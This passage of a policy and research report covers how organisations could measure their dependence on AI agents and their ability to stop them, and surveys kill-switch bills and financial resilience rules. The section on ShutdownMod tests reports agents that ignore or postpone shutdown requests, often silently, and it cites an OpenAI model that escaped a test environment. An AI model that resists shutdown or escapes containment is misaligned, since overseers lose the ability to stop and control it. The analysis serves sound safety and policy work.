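Researchers would also have to separate the effect of an agent's age from the effect of general progress in AI. If a two-year-old agent is easier to replace in 2029 than a similar one was in 2027, better models may explain the difference. Researchers would need to compare agents that started in different years but do similar work, with a record of how many people at each company could still do that work and which other models the company had ready.

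## Measuring dependence and the ability to stop

The insurer's directors can't tell how complete their register is, and nobody has checked whether the 12 remaining handlers could process 400 claims a day without the agent. Five measures could replace some of this guesswork. The combined scheme is a proposal, not an established standard.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Register coverage | Listed dependents ÷ estimated dependents | How much each dependent would suffer |
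| Fallback ratio | Work possible without the agent ÷ normal work | Quality, and how long staff could keep going |
| Time to safe stop | Time the last dependent is running acceptably − time of the order | Dependents that nobody knows to check |
| Drill success rate | Stop drills that reach their planned end ÷ stop drills begun | How demanding the drills were |
| Reversal rate | Stops later reversed ÷ all stops | Why people reversed them, and stops nobody dared to order |

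Register coverage gives every dependent equal weight, so leaving out the reinsurer lowers it no more than leaving out one garage. The fallback ratio is an average, so it can hide a gap in one kind of claim. If the 12 handlers could price windscreens but none could assess a flooded house, the insurer's ratio for flood claims would be zero, whatever the overall figure. Calculating the ratio separately for each kind of claim would be safer.

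Companies are more likely to publish how fast they can halt an agent than how long whatever depends on it takes to recover. Even halting an agent can take several steps, because powerful systems run on many computers and have no single off switch, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced tools that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Measured times are more useful than targets like these, since the agent that reached the internet from OpenAI's training environment in September ran for hours after the alert.

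A drill success rate is reliable only after many drills. An insurer whose drills fail one time in three still has about a 20 percent chance of passing four in a row. The reversal rate needs an explanation of each case. The returns of GPT-4o and Fable 5 both count as reversals, but only GPT-4o's return suggests that the supplier had underestimated how much people needed the model.

### Searching logs and code

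To calculate register coverage, the insurer has to estimate how many dependents the agent has. The easiest way to start is to log every time a person or program opens the agent's decisions, notes and fraud scores. Over three months, the log would show the legal department's nightly script, if the script had its own account. It would also show programs that don't depend on the agent, such as a backup tool that copies every file.

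Meta runs a much larger search of this kind for the opposite purpose. Its Systematic Code and Asset Removal Framework (SCARF) looks for unused data and code so that Meta can delete them. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) explains that, for each type of data, SCARF searches the company's code for anything that appears to refer to it and counts how often live systems read it, ignoring backups.

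If both searches find nothing, SCARF notifies the responsible engineers. After a set period, even if they haven't replied, it blocks all attempts to read or write the data to test the effect of deleting it. Anything that still needs the data then fails, but engineers can restore access because the data is still there. SCARF deletes the data only after a second waiting period, and many of Meta's systems keep backups for a while after that.

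In one year, Meta's cleanup tool SCARF removed petabytes of data belonging to 12.8 million data types in 21 storage systems. It had also deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years, according to Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023). An early version examined each piece of code separately. When Meta switched to mapping all the connections between pieces of code at once, SCARF removed nearly 50 percent more dead code from one of its largest codebases. The map lets SCARF detect groups of programs that refer to one another but that nothing else uses.

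SCARF still makes mistakes. Some programs build the name of the code they need only while running, so a search for direct references misses the connection. Meta therefore also searches for the names as plain text, and would rather keep dead code than delete live code. Some wrong deletions have still reached the live service, though Meta doesn't say how many. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023), a conference paper on the system, notes how little earlier research there was on removing code at industrial scale.

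The insurer would need both kinds of search for the same reason Meta does. An old script that nobody runs still looks like a dependent in the code, and a program that runs once a year can look unused in three months of logs. AI is making some of the cleanup cheaper. The delivery company DoorDash (2026) built an agent that removes stale feature flags (switches in code that once turned features on or off). It produced usable changes for 45 of 50 flags, at an average of $4.79 and about 14 minutes each. But Meta and DoorDash were searching their own code, whereas some of the insurer's dependents are other businesses.

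### Brownouts

Logs show who reads the agent's output but not who would have trouble without it. To learn that, the insurer has to switch the agent off temporarily. Companies sometimes do this before retiring software, using scheduled interruptions called brownouts that usually grow longer.

Let's Encrypt is a non-profit that issues the certificates websites use to encrypt their traffic. It used brownouts to retire ACMEv1, an old protocol for requesting certificates. It began emailing affected subscribers in January 2020 but had no email address for some of them. A brownout would make those subscribers' software report an error, which somebody might then investigate.

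Let's Encrypt's *End of Life Plan for ACMEv1* (2019) originally allowed 24-hour interruptions, or brownouts, at most once a month from the start of 2021. Let's Encrypt later decided that this wouldn't alert enough people, so it scheduled two brownouts a month, on different days of the week and at different times of the month. They lasted six hours each in January, 24 in February, 48 in March and 72 in April, then five and seven days in May. Let's Encrypt switched ACMEv1 off permanently on 1 June. Because it advised subscribers to renew certificates 30 days before they expired, most software that failed during a brownout would have time to try again.

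By the final cutoff, ACMEv1 accounted for 0.6 percent of the certificates Let's Encrypt issued, according to a later post in the same thread (*End of Life Plan for ACMEv1*, 2021). The post doesn't give the share before the brownouts began, so it is hard to separate the effect of the brownouts from that of the emails.

Longer interruptions matter because many dependents need a service only occasionally. If the insurer's finance department uses an agent on four days a year, a one-day outage on a random date has about a 1 percent chance of affecting it, and a seven-day outage about 8 percent. It would be better to ask when the department files its return and run a drill then, but that works only for dependents the insurer already knows about.

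Two business-software companies, Keap and Thryv, planned brownouts of very different lengths. Keap's *Reminder Legacy API Key brownouts start tonight* announces a one-hour interruption to help customers find "previously unknown traffic" that uses an old kind of password. Thryv scheduled brownouts of 48 hours in September 2026, 84 in October and 96 in December, with a notice inside its software 48 hours before each. Thryv's customers can opt out by contacting the company, which weakens the test but gives the company a record of customers who depend on what is being switched off.

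### Google's planned outages

Unlike Let's Encrypt, which was preparing people for a permanent loss, Google interrupts services that it intends to keep. The best-known example is Chubby, a lock service that lets programs on many computers agree on matters such as which of them may change a shared file.

Global failures of Google's Chubby service were so rare that other teams built services as though it would never go down, Marc Alvidrez writes in the *Service Level Objectives* chapter of Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*. When Chubby did fail, those services failed too, and users noticed many of the outages. Google's engineers now make sure that Chubby meets its availability target without greatly exceeding it. If real failures in a quarter haven't used up the allowed downtime, the engineers take Chubby down on purpose.

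For example, a target of 99.99 percent would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a quarter. If Chubby had failed for three minutes, the engineers could switch it off for another ten. Teams that depend on Chubby unreasonably then find out soon after creating the dependence, while their design is still fairly easy to change. Alvidrez doesn't report how many such teams the outages have exposed.

According to the chapter, "users build on the reality of what you offer", whatever the official promise. The insurer could apply this to its agent by promising other departments 99 percent availability, which leaves about 22 hours a quarter for failures and drills. A department that couldn't cope with 22 hours without the agent would then have a reason to say so.

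Google also runs an exercise that lists what depends on a system. *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a set of servers that Google provided only for testing. The support team could wait a business day before looking at a fault, so the servers might be down for 48 hours before anybody started to repair them. Experimental services came to rely on them anyway, and those services then became important. When the servers went down for a few hours, there was "widespread consternation".

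Every quarter, the owners of those servers now send out a warning and then block every service except a short list of approved ones. They keep the block in place for several hours, or lift it quickly if it causes a major problem. Afterward they get a list of the services that were using the servers improperly, and help the owners of those services move them elsewhere. The approved services go untested, but the server owners already know about those.

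This is probably the better model for the insurer, since a drill that doesn't produce a list of names causes disruption without making the register more complete. The insurer would also have to note who phones to complain, because no server can record those names.

### Estimating the dependents that nobody found

Suppose the insurer searches three months of logs and finds 60 dependents. It then runs a planned outage and finds 45, of which 30 were also in the logs. It has now identified 75 dependents (60 + 45 − 30), and it can use the overlap to estimate how many it has still missed.

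Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch has marks. At the insurer, the logs had already found 30 of the 45 dependents that the outage exposed, or two thirds. If the logs found two thirds of all dependents, then the 60 they found are two thirds of the total:

estimated dependents = (found in logs × found by outage) ÷ found by both

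= (60 × 45) ÷ 30 = 90

About 15 dependents therefore have still not been found, and the 40 in the register make up 44 percent of the total. If all 40 are among the 75 the insurer has now found, adding the other 35 would raise coverage to 83 percent. Coverage would soon fall again, because new dependents keep forming between searches.

Even if the method's assumptions hold, an overlap of only 30 leaves the estimate uncertain by chance, with a reasonable range of roughly 77 to 102. The most important assumption is independence, which means that a dependent in the logs is no more likely than any other to be exposed by the outage.

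That assumption usually fails. A department that consults the agent every hour will appear in the logs and notice an outage immediately, but both searches may miss one that uses it twice a year. The overlap then consists mostly of heavy users, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were. The following invented figures produce the insurer's results exactly, but with a much larger total.

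| Dependents | True number | In the logs | Found by the outage | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| Occasional users | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 60 | 45 | 30 |

The formula still gives 90, but the insurer has 150 dependents. It has missed 75 of them, not the 15 that the formula implies, and its register covers only 27 percent. Estimating the two groups separately would correct the error, since 40 × 35 ÷ 28 is 50 and 20 × 10 ÷ 2 is 100. However, the second estimate relies on only two dependents that appeared in both searches. If only one had appeared in both, the estimate for occasional users would have been 200.

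The method can also give too high a figure. Logs tend to reveal software and outages people who complain, so the two lists may overlap less than they would by chance. The overlap will also look too small if the same script appears under an account number in the logs and as "the legal team's spreadsheet" in the outage report. The insurer should check for such duplicates before calculating the figure.

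Even with these problems, the estimate is more informative than a bare count of 75, which people can easily mistake for a complete one. The insurer can check the estimate against the old register. If ten of the register's 40 dependents turned up in neither search, the insurer would already know of 85, and a total of 90 would look much too low.

### A 24-hour drill at the insurer

The outage could also test the fallback. Suppose the insurer switches its agent off for 24 hours. At a fallback ratio of 20 percent, 1,600 claims are waiting when the agent returns. If the agent then takes over the new claims, the handlers need four more days to clear the backlog.

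The drill would show whether 20 percent is correct. If the handlers have slowed down and process only 300 claims, the true ratio is 15 percent. They might also discover that half of them no longer have permission to release a payment, which the insurer can fix in an afternoon. Garages would start to telephone within hours, and at midnight the payments program would run without the agent, so staff could see whether the program sent any money twice.

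The insurer would learn much less from a single Tuesday about people who use the agent's work weekly or yearly. The reinsurer would notice nothing if its totals were due on Friday. The analysts who set premiums from the agent's records would lose one day of entries from a year of data. The drill also couldn't show whether the handlers could keep up the pace for a month, or how quickly the insurer could hire 48 more.

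It wouldn't measure the time to safe stop either, because the backlog would still be growing when the agent came back on. The drill would have ended before the dependents were running acceptably, so the insurer should record the result as "more than 24 hours". If it wrote down 24 hours, or left the drill out of its average, the agent would seem easier to stop than it is.

A smaller drill might be less disruptive but could mislead the directors in another way. If the insurer switched the agent off only in a region with a tenth of its claims, its 12 handlers could easily process the region's 200 claims that day, and the fallback would appear complete. To learn anything about a full stop, the insurer would have to give the region only its share of the staff, about one handler.

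### Whether agents obey a request to stop

All of this assumes that the agent stops. The *ShutdownMod* tests check that separately by inserting shutdown requests into recorded runs. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks carried out by typing commands) and SWE-chat (recorded sessions between developers and coding agents). They ran 63,000 tests across seven models, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption.

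An agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm the request came from its operator. Across all models, agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2 and for the tests in which they planted false requests in the task data, where stopping was a mistake.

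| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a false request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop when it had no way to check them, but ignored none when it could check. An organisation could therefore make some agents much more obedient by giving them a way to recognise their operator. Without such a check, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones.

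The check didn't prevent every failure. On SWE-chat, about 61 percent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. When a spending-limit warning explicitly ordered Kimi K3 to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to finish quickly. On the two benchmarks, most agents that failed to comply issued the next command without openly refusing, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would miss them.

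The tests measured what an agent proposed to do next. The researchers blocked its commands, so an agent that chose to stop did not actually shut down a running process. Agents may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two AI judges rated the benchmark recordings as very likely to be tests, but rated SWE-chat about the same as transcripts from real deployments. SWE-chat's 1.4 percent is therefore probably the most realistic figure. All three collections involve programming, and other work, such as claims handling, might give different results.

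A small failure rate matters more when an organisation has to stop many copies of an agent. Suppose each of the insurer's 42 claims in progress has its own copy, and each copy has an independent 3.6 percent chance of carrying on after being told to stop. The chance that all 42 stop is only about 21 percent. The insurer should therefore be able to halt the processes from outside, even if the agent usually stops when told.

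Compliance should be reported alongside the other five measures but not combined with them. An organisation that averaged it with the fallback ratio could score well because its agent complies with stop requests, even if it couldn't switch the agent off without serious disruption. *ShutdownMod* also leaves out agents that prevent the request from being made, so an agent that persuaded its manager never to order a stop would get a perfect score.

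### Published tests by organisations

Published results from organisations that have switched off their own AI agents as a test are hard to find. Synthetic Users, a company whose product relies on outside AI models, ran a related exercise on 26 March 2026 (*Business Continuity Exercise 2026*). In four hours, staff rehearsed an outage of the company's hosting platform and tested its dependence on its model providers. They switched providers without changing any code, using a setting called LLM Shuffle. Some of the company's computer environments needed manual repairs, and staff planned monthly checks to keep them consistent.

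That exercise tested a substitute for the model. The company never had to do the work without AI, so its success is some evidence that a model is easy to replace, but it provides no evidence about the fallback ratio. Synthetic Users also reported on its own performance, although it published the faults it found.

Hospitals have more experience of rehearsing without computers. In Operation Unplugged, about 600 staff at six hospitals and other parts of Johns Hopkins Medicine practised for an IT outage, with 30 evaluators and controllers taking part (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*). They had more than four months to prepare, which they used to print telephone numbers and copy patient records. An insurer could prepare for a drill in much the same way.

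### Objections to drills and targets

Drills can harm people, and the insurer's drill would leave 1,600 customers waiting. Let's Encrypt could justify its brownouts because subscribers were going to lose ACMEv1 anyway. An organisation that plans to keep its agent has to argue that it may one day be forced to stop using it, and that a few hours of disruption now will prevent something worse.

That argument is stronger if the organisation limits the damage. The insurer could start with an hour, lengthen each drill only if the previous one went well, and keep handlers free for the most urgent claims. Like the owners of Google's test servers, it should be able to turn everything back on quickly. Some agents may be too important to switch off even for an hour. Their owners could instead block the output to one department at a time, or have staff work through copies of old cases, though these methods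 will find fewer dependents.

Preparation makes drill results better than they would be in an emergency. The Johns Hopkins staff had four months of warning in which to print what they needed, whereas an attacker would have given them none. But preparation is also part of a drill's benefit, since staff still have the printed telephone numbers afterwards. The insurer could announce its first drill in full, then announce only the month of the next one, and compare the results. A large fall in the fallback ratio would show how much the first result had depended on the warning.

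Staff may also manipulate a measure once their managers set a target for it. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were running agents excessively to improve their positions, according to The Next Web (2026), citing the *Financial Times*. Register coverage would be just as easy to manipulate. If the insurer searched its logs but skipped the planned outage, it would know of only 60 dependents, and the same register would appear to cover 67 percent of dependents instead of 44 percent. A manager could get a perfect drill success rate by holding every drill on a Sunday night, or a reversal rate of zero by never reversing a mistaken stop.

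The insurer can make cheating harder by having someone outside the claims department choose the dates and count the dependents. It should also publish the numbers used to calculate each ratio, including how many dependents each search found and how long each drill lasted. It might reward managers for finding new dependents, though some would then list people who barely use the agent. People would have less reason to cheat if the insurer used the measures to decide where to spend money on fallbacks and did not tie bonuses to the results.

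The hardest objection to answer is that a short outage is weak evidence of what would happen if an agent were lost permanently. Digital Health Insights' *Would your hospital survive 48 hours without Epic?* (2026) puts the average hospital's downtime after a major IT failure or cyberattack at more than four weeks. A one-day drill could make a permanent stop look easier than it would be, because people can postpone work for a day but not for a month. It could also make a permanent stop look harder, because people may cope better after the first week than on the first day, once they have had time to find other tools and hire help.

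The insurer could test a longer absence on a small scale. At the old rate of about 33 claims a day each, six handlers could process all 200 daily claims from one region. If they did so for a month, the insurer would learn whether they regained their speed, what the manual lacked, and who relied on the agent for monthly work. It would need temporary staff to cover the handlers' usual checks on the agent. The trial couldn't show how long it would take to hire and train 48 people for the other regions, so the insurer would have to estimate that from its past recruitment.

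## What laws require to be recorded and planned

A law could make AI agents easier to stop by requiring an off switch, a list of the systems in use, a list of who depends on each system, or a tested way to work without that system. Laws and bills about AI mostly require the switch or the list of systems. Rules for banks and insurers come closest to requiring the other two, although regulators wrote them for computer failures in general.

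| Rule | Off switch | List of systems | List of dependents | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Yes, at the supplier | No | No | Regulator must consider a backup |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US bill) | Standards for revoking access | Yes | No | No |
| US federal AI inventories | No | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Partly | Partly | Optional |
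| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | For network connections | Yes | Partly | Yes, for critical functions |
| British operational resilience rules | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for important services |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would regulate the suppliers of the most powerful AI systems. It would cover a company if the computing used to develop its system would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, the company offers the system to others through an online service, and it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the detailed rules and would revise the definitions every year.

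Under a literal reading of the revenue test, Anthropic's Fable 5 would have escaped the rules until 2027, because it came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025. The department could close this gap by counting revenue from a whole family of models.

Each supplier would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from answering
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
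- shut the system down

A supplier could do all of this without knowing what any customer would lose. The insurer would have no duties under the bill, because it runs its agent for its own use and doesn't offer the model to anyone else.

Suppliers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, a loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Once such an incident occurs, the secretary of homeland security could order the supplier to use any of its off switches, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

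The order would have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The secretary would therefore have to weigh the harm from leaving the system on, but could ignore the disruption that switching it off might cause, because the clause doesn't mention it.

### Provisions that need a list nobody has to make

Elsewhere the bill does recognise that people may depend on a model. When the department writes its rules, it must consider graduated responses, from slowing a model down to shutting it off. One is to move an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk that a response could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies. But it only has to consider these points, so its rules might not require a backup or an assessment of the disruption.

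Either provision would work only if somebody knew which operations depend on the model, and the bill does not require anyone to find out. A supplier can see which accounts send it requests, but it may not know that a water company uses the model through another firm's software.

The duty to notify users has the same weakness. After an emergency order, the supplier must tell each operator or user about the order and how far it might affect them, "to the extent practicable". The insurer's supplier could warn it that the model was being shut down, but not that 1,600 claims a day would go unanswered, because the supplier doesn't know that 48 handlers have left. It would have no way to reach the garages. The notice could also arrive after the shutdown, since the bill sets no minimum warning period.

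An earlier version of the model would often be a good fallback. In June, for example, most customers of Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8. But an earlier version would be useless if the order covered it too, or if the supplier had already retired it.

The bill calls its range of responses a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". The term appears to come from *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper adapts incident-response methods from cybersecurity and describes steps a developer could take after releasing a dangerous model, from restricting particular users or features to removing the model from the market.

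O'Brien, Ee and Williams advised developers to agree with downstream users that these steps are allowed. A customer that agrees to this knows it may lose the model and has a reason to prepare. The developer could also use the agreement to ask what the customer uses the model for and how long it could manage without it. The bill adopted the range of responses but does not require suppliers to make this agreement.

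### Penalties, appeals and progress in Congress

The department could fine a supplier up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine could be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A supplier that failed to notify its users could in principle also face the larger fine, but the phrase "to the extent practicable" would give it an easy defence. Suppliers would therefore have a much stronger reason to shut down quickly than to soften the effect on customers.

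Only the supplier, not the insurer, could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force during this time. If the process took the full week and new claims arrived every day, the insurer would have 11,200 claims waiting. The supplier could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

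Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends.

The bill might not have applied to the events that its sponsors cite. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says in a press release (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind two incidents. In one, an OpenAI model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other was the use of export law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the bill excludes events during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI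 had not released. The June export order probably also falls outside the bill, since nobody had reported deaths, damage on the required scale or a loss of control.

### An inventory of agents and a switch for companies

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 9 September, is closer to the insurer's problem. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for finding every agent on an organisation's systems, checking who built it, monitoring it and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to Gottheimer's office (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

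A continuous inventory would help the insurer find the letter-drafting agents that its handlers built without permission, and would show that the claims agent can reach the bank and the ledger. The agent needs that access to work, but the directors also need to know who depends on the agent. The legal department's script could be missing from even a perfect inventory, because it isn't an agent and reads only a log. Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security, support the bill and might gain customers from a duty to discover agents.

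Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). Paul said that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

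### What auditors found in US federal inventories

US civilian agencies must compile an inventory of their AI uses every year. A presidential order introduced this requirement in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into law. The inventories show how well a list of systems works when the law requires an organisation to keep one.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 23 agencies' inventories of AI uses in *Artificial Intelligence: Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023). Twenty of the agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of those 20 had given comprehensive information about each use, and the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries.

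In a separate audit published in February 2024, the GAO looked at how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department's inventory listed two such uses, but officials told the auditors that one wasn't AI. The same department would decide which AI systems to shut down under the AI Kill Switch Act, though a mistake in one small inventory is weak evidence of how it would handle an emergency.

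These audits are better at finding faults in the entries than at finding missing entries, because an auditor can see a blank field but has to search an agency's systems to discover an AI tool that nobody listed. Both audits also predate the spread of agents, which are harder to list.

An entry describes what a system is for, but agencies don't have to list the people and programs that rely on it. The duty also doesn't apply to the Defense Department, so when Hegseth ordered his department to remove Claude, no one could have used these inventories to find where it was.

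### The stop button in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people overseeing a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk uses include sorting job applications, assessing loan applicants, and pricing life or health insurance.

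The words "safe state" could require more than an off switch. An agent that stops after paying a claim but before recording the payment is arguably not in a safe state, so a supplier might have to make it finish its current step. But the phrase describes only the system being stopped, so a claims agent could halt safely and still leave customers and garages waiting for weeks.

Other articles of the Act cover part of what is missing. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and some private users must assess its effect on people's rights and list the categories of people it is likely to affect. That list would probably include customers whose loan applications the system evaluates, but not a department that reads the system's output every night. The Act also mentions backup plans as one way for a supplier to make a system robust, but doesn't require them.

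None of this applies yet, because the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the insurer's agent might stay outside the rules, because the Act's list covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not the handling of claims for burst pipes.

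### Registers and exit plans in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers AI that a firm buys as a computing service, though it doesn't single out AI. Firms must keep a register of all their contracts for computing services. They must also identify the business processes that depend on outside suppliers and map the links between their most important systems.

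For services that support a critical or important function, firms use the register's standard form to record how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether they have an exit plan, and how serious losing the service would be. An insurer that filled this in honestly would have a rough estimate, before any alarm, of how difficult and disruptive it would be to switch the service off. DORA also requires firms to have exit plans for these services, test them, and review them periodically.

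In 2024 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities ran a trial in which about 1,000 firms sent in their registers. Only 6.5 percent passed all 116 data quality checks. Half of the others failed fewer than five, so many of the faults may have been minor. The firms were volunteers practising with a new form, so later registers should be better. However, the checks tested whether the entries were complete and consistent, so a register that left out an important supplier could still have passed all 116.

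DORA would fill some of the gaps in the insurer's register. It would require the insurer to record its model supplier and might reveal that its letter-writing software runs on the same model. It would do little to show that the garage relies on being paid within two hours, because a firm's map covers only its own processes. The insurer could also meet much of the exit requirement by arranging to switch to another model, but that would not help if the directors had to stop the agent itself.

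### Impact tolerances in British finance

Since March 2022, British regulators have required banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services, the ones whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption it considers tolerable, usually expressed as a length of time. It must also map the people, processes, technology and information that the service needs, and test whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible circumstances. Firms had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could.

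Suppose the insurer decides that no customer should wait more than ten days for a decision. With the agent off, the backlog grows by 1,600 claims a day and the 12 handlers clear 400. Someone who claims after the agent has been off for t days joins a queue of 1,600t claims, so the wait is:

1,600t ÷ 400 = 4t days

The wait reaches ten days after the agent has been off for two and a half days. The insurer would therefore have to hire handlers, find another system or deal with urgent claims first. It could work this out without a complete list of what depends on the agent, because the limit applies to the service customers receive, whatever the cause of the failure.

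This is a strength of the British approach, but it protects only what the firm has called important. The insurer would probably count paying claims as important, but not the reinsurer's weekly totals. A firm could also choose scenarios that are too easy, such as an agent that fails on a quiet Sunday and comes back on Monday. The rules require severe scenarios, but supervisors have to judge whether a month without any AI model is plausible. After the Pentagon's experience and the June shutdown, it would be hard to argue that losing a particular model is implausible.

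### The dispute over kill-switch laws

Supporters of the American bill want a guarantee that somebody can stop a dangerous model. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in Lieu's press release that no law ensures the largest developers can shut their systems down. The release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported such a requirement. People who agree that a switch should exist may still disagree about when to use it, especially if the shutdown would stop something they need.

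Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, compared the bill to a car's brakes. He argued that developers who can shut down their agents will release them faster, use them for more important work and win more customers. If he is right, the switch could make dependence worse, because companies reassured by it might dismiss their handlers sooner, which would make the switch harder to use. This is a reason to require a fallback along with the switch rather than to go without the switch, since companies are giving important work to agents anyway.

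Some critics fear the disruption from shutting down AI more than the AI itself. The title of a Washington Examiner opinion article, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), states this view in its strongest form. If hospitals or power companies relied on a widely used model, a government that shut it down could certainly do great harm, and so could a criminal who gained control of the switch. But refusing to pass the bill would leave that dependence in place, and a supplier can already turn off its own model, as can a technical failure.

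A government could also misuse the power. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the June order against Anthropic showed the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would add some limits by requiring the secretary to identify a specific kind of incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the supplier asked for a review. But it would not repeal the export law that the government used in June, so officials could choose whichever power had fewer conditions.

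A kill-switch law also can't work for every model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warned that their corrections would be largely unenforceable for open models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. The insurer could use such a copy as a fallback during a shutdown. That would help its customers, but it would weaken the shutdown order if the copy were also dangerous.

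### Britain's refusal and its later proposal

In Britain, the member of parliament Alex Sobel proposed a broader kill switch. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down during an AI emergency, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, the campaign group behind it. A data centre may run many services besides the dangerous AI. If the insurer kept its ledger and its old claims software in the same building as its agent, the order would stop both the agent and its fallback. To foresee this, a minister would need to know what each data centre runs and for whom.

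The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). The government reportedly argued that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model stayed available elsewhere (BBC report quoted in Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). That is a different argument from saying that Britain depends on AI, which is how the Cabinet Office's words might be read. It is persuasive for a model that attacks British systems from abroad, but less so for an agent that is making errors inside a British hospital or bank, where a domestic order could stop the harm.

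Some British companies have the opposite worry about foreign suppliers, that another government could cut off their services. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*, a critic named Boost called a British switch a good first step but said that public bodies must also buy more British technology. The article cites a survey by Proton, which sells privacy software, in which 74 percent of respondents worried about losing access to services. Buying from a British supplier would protect a hospital from a foreign order, but the hospital would still need to know who depends on the product in case the supplier failed or the product went wrong.

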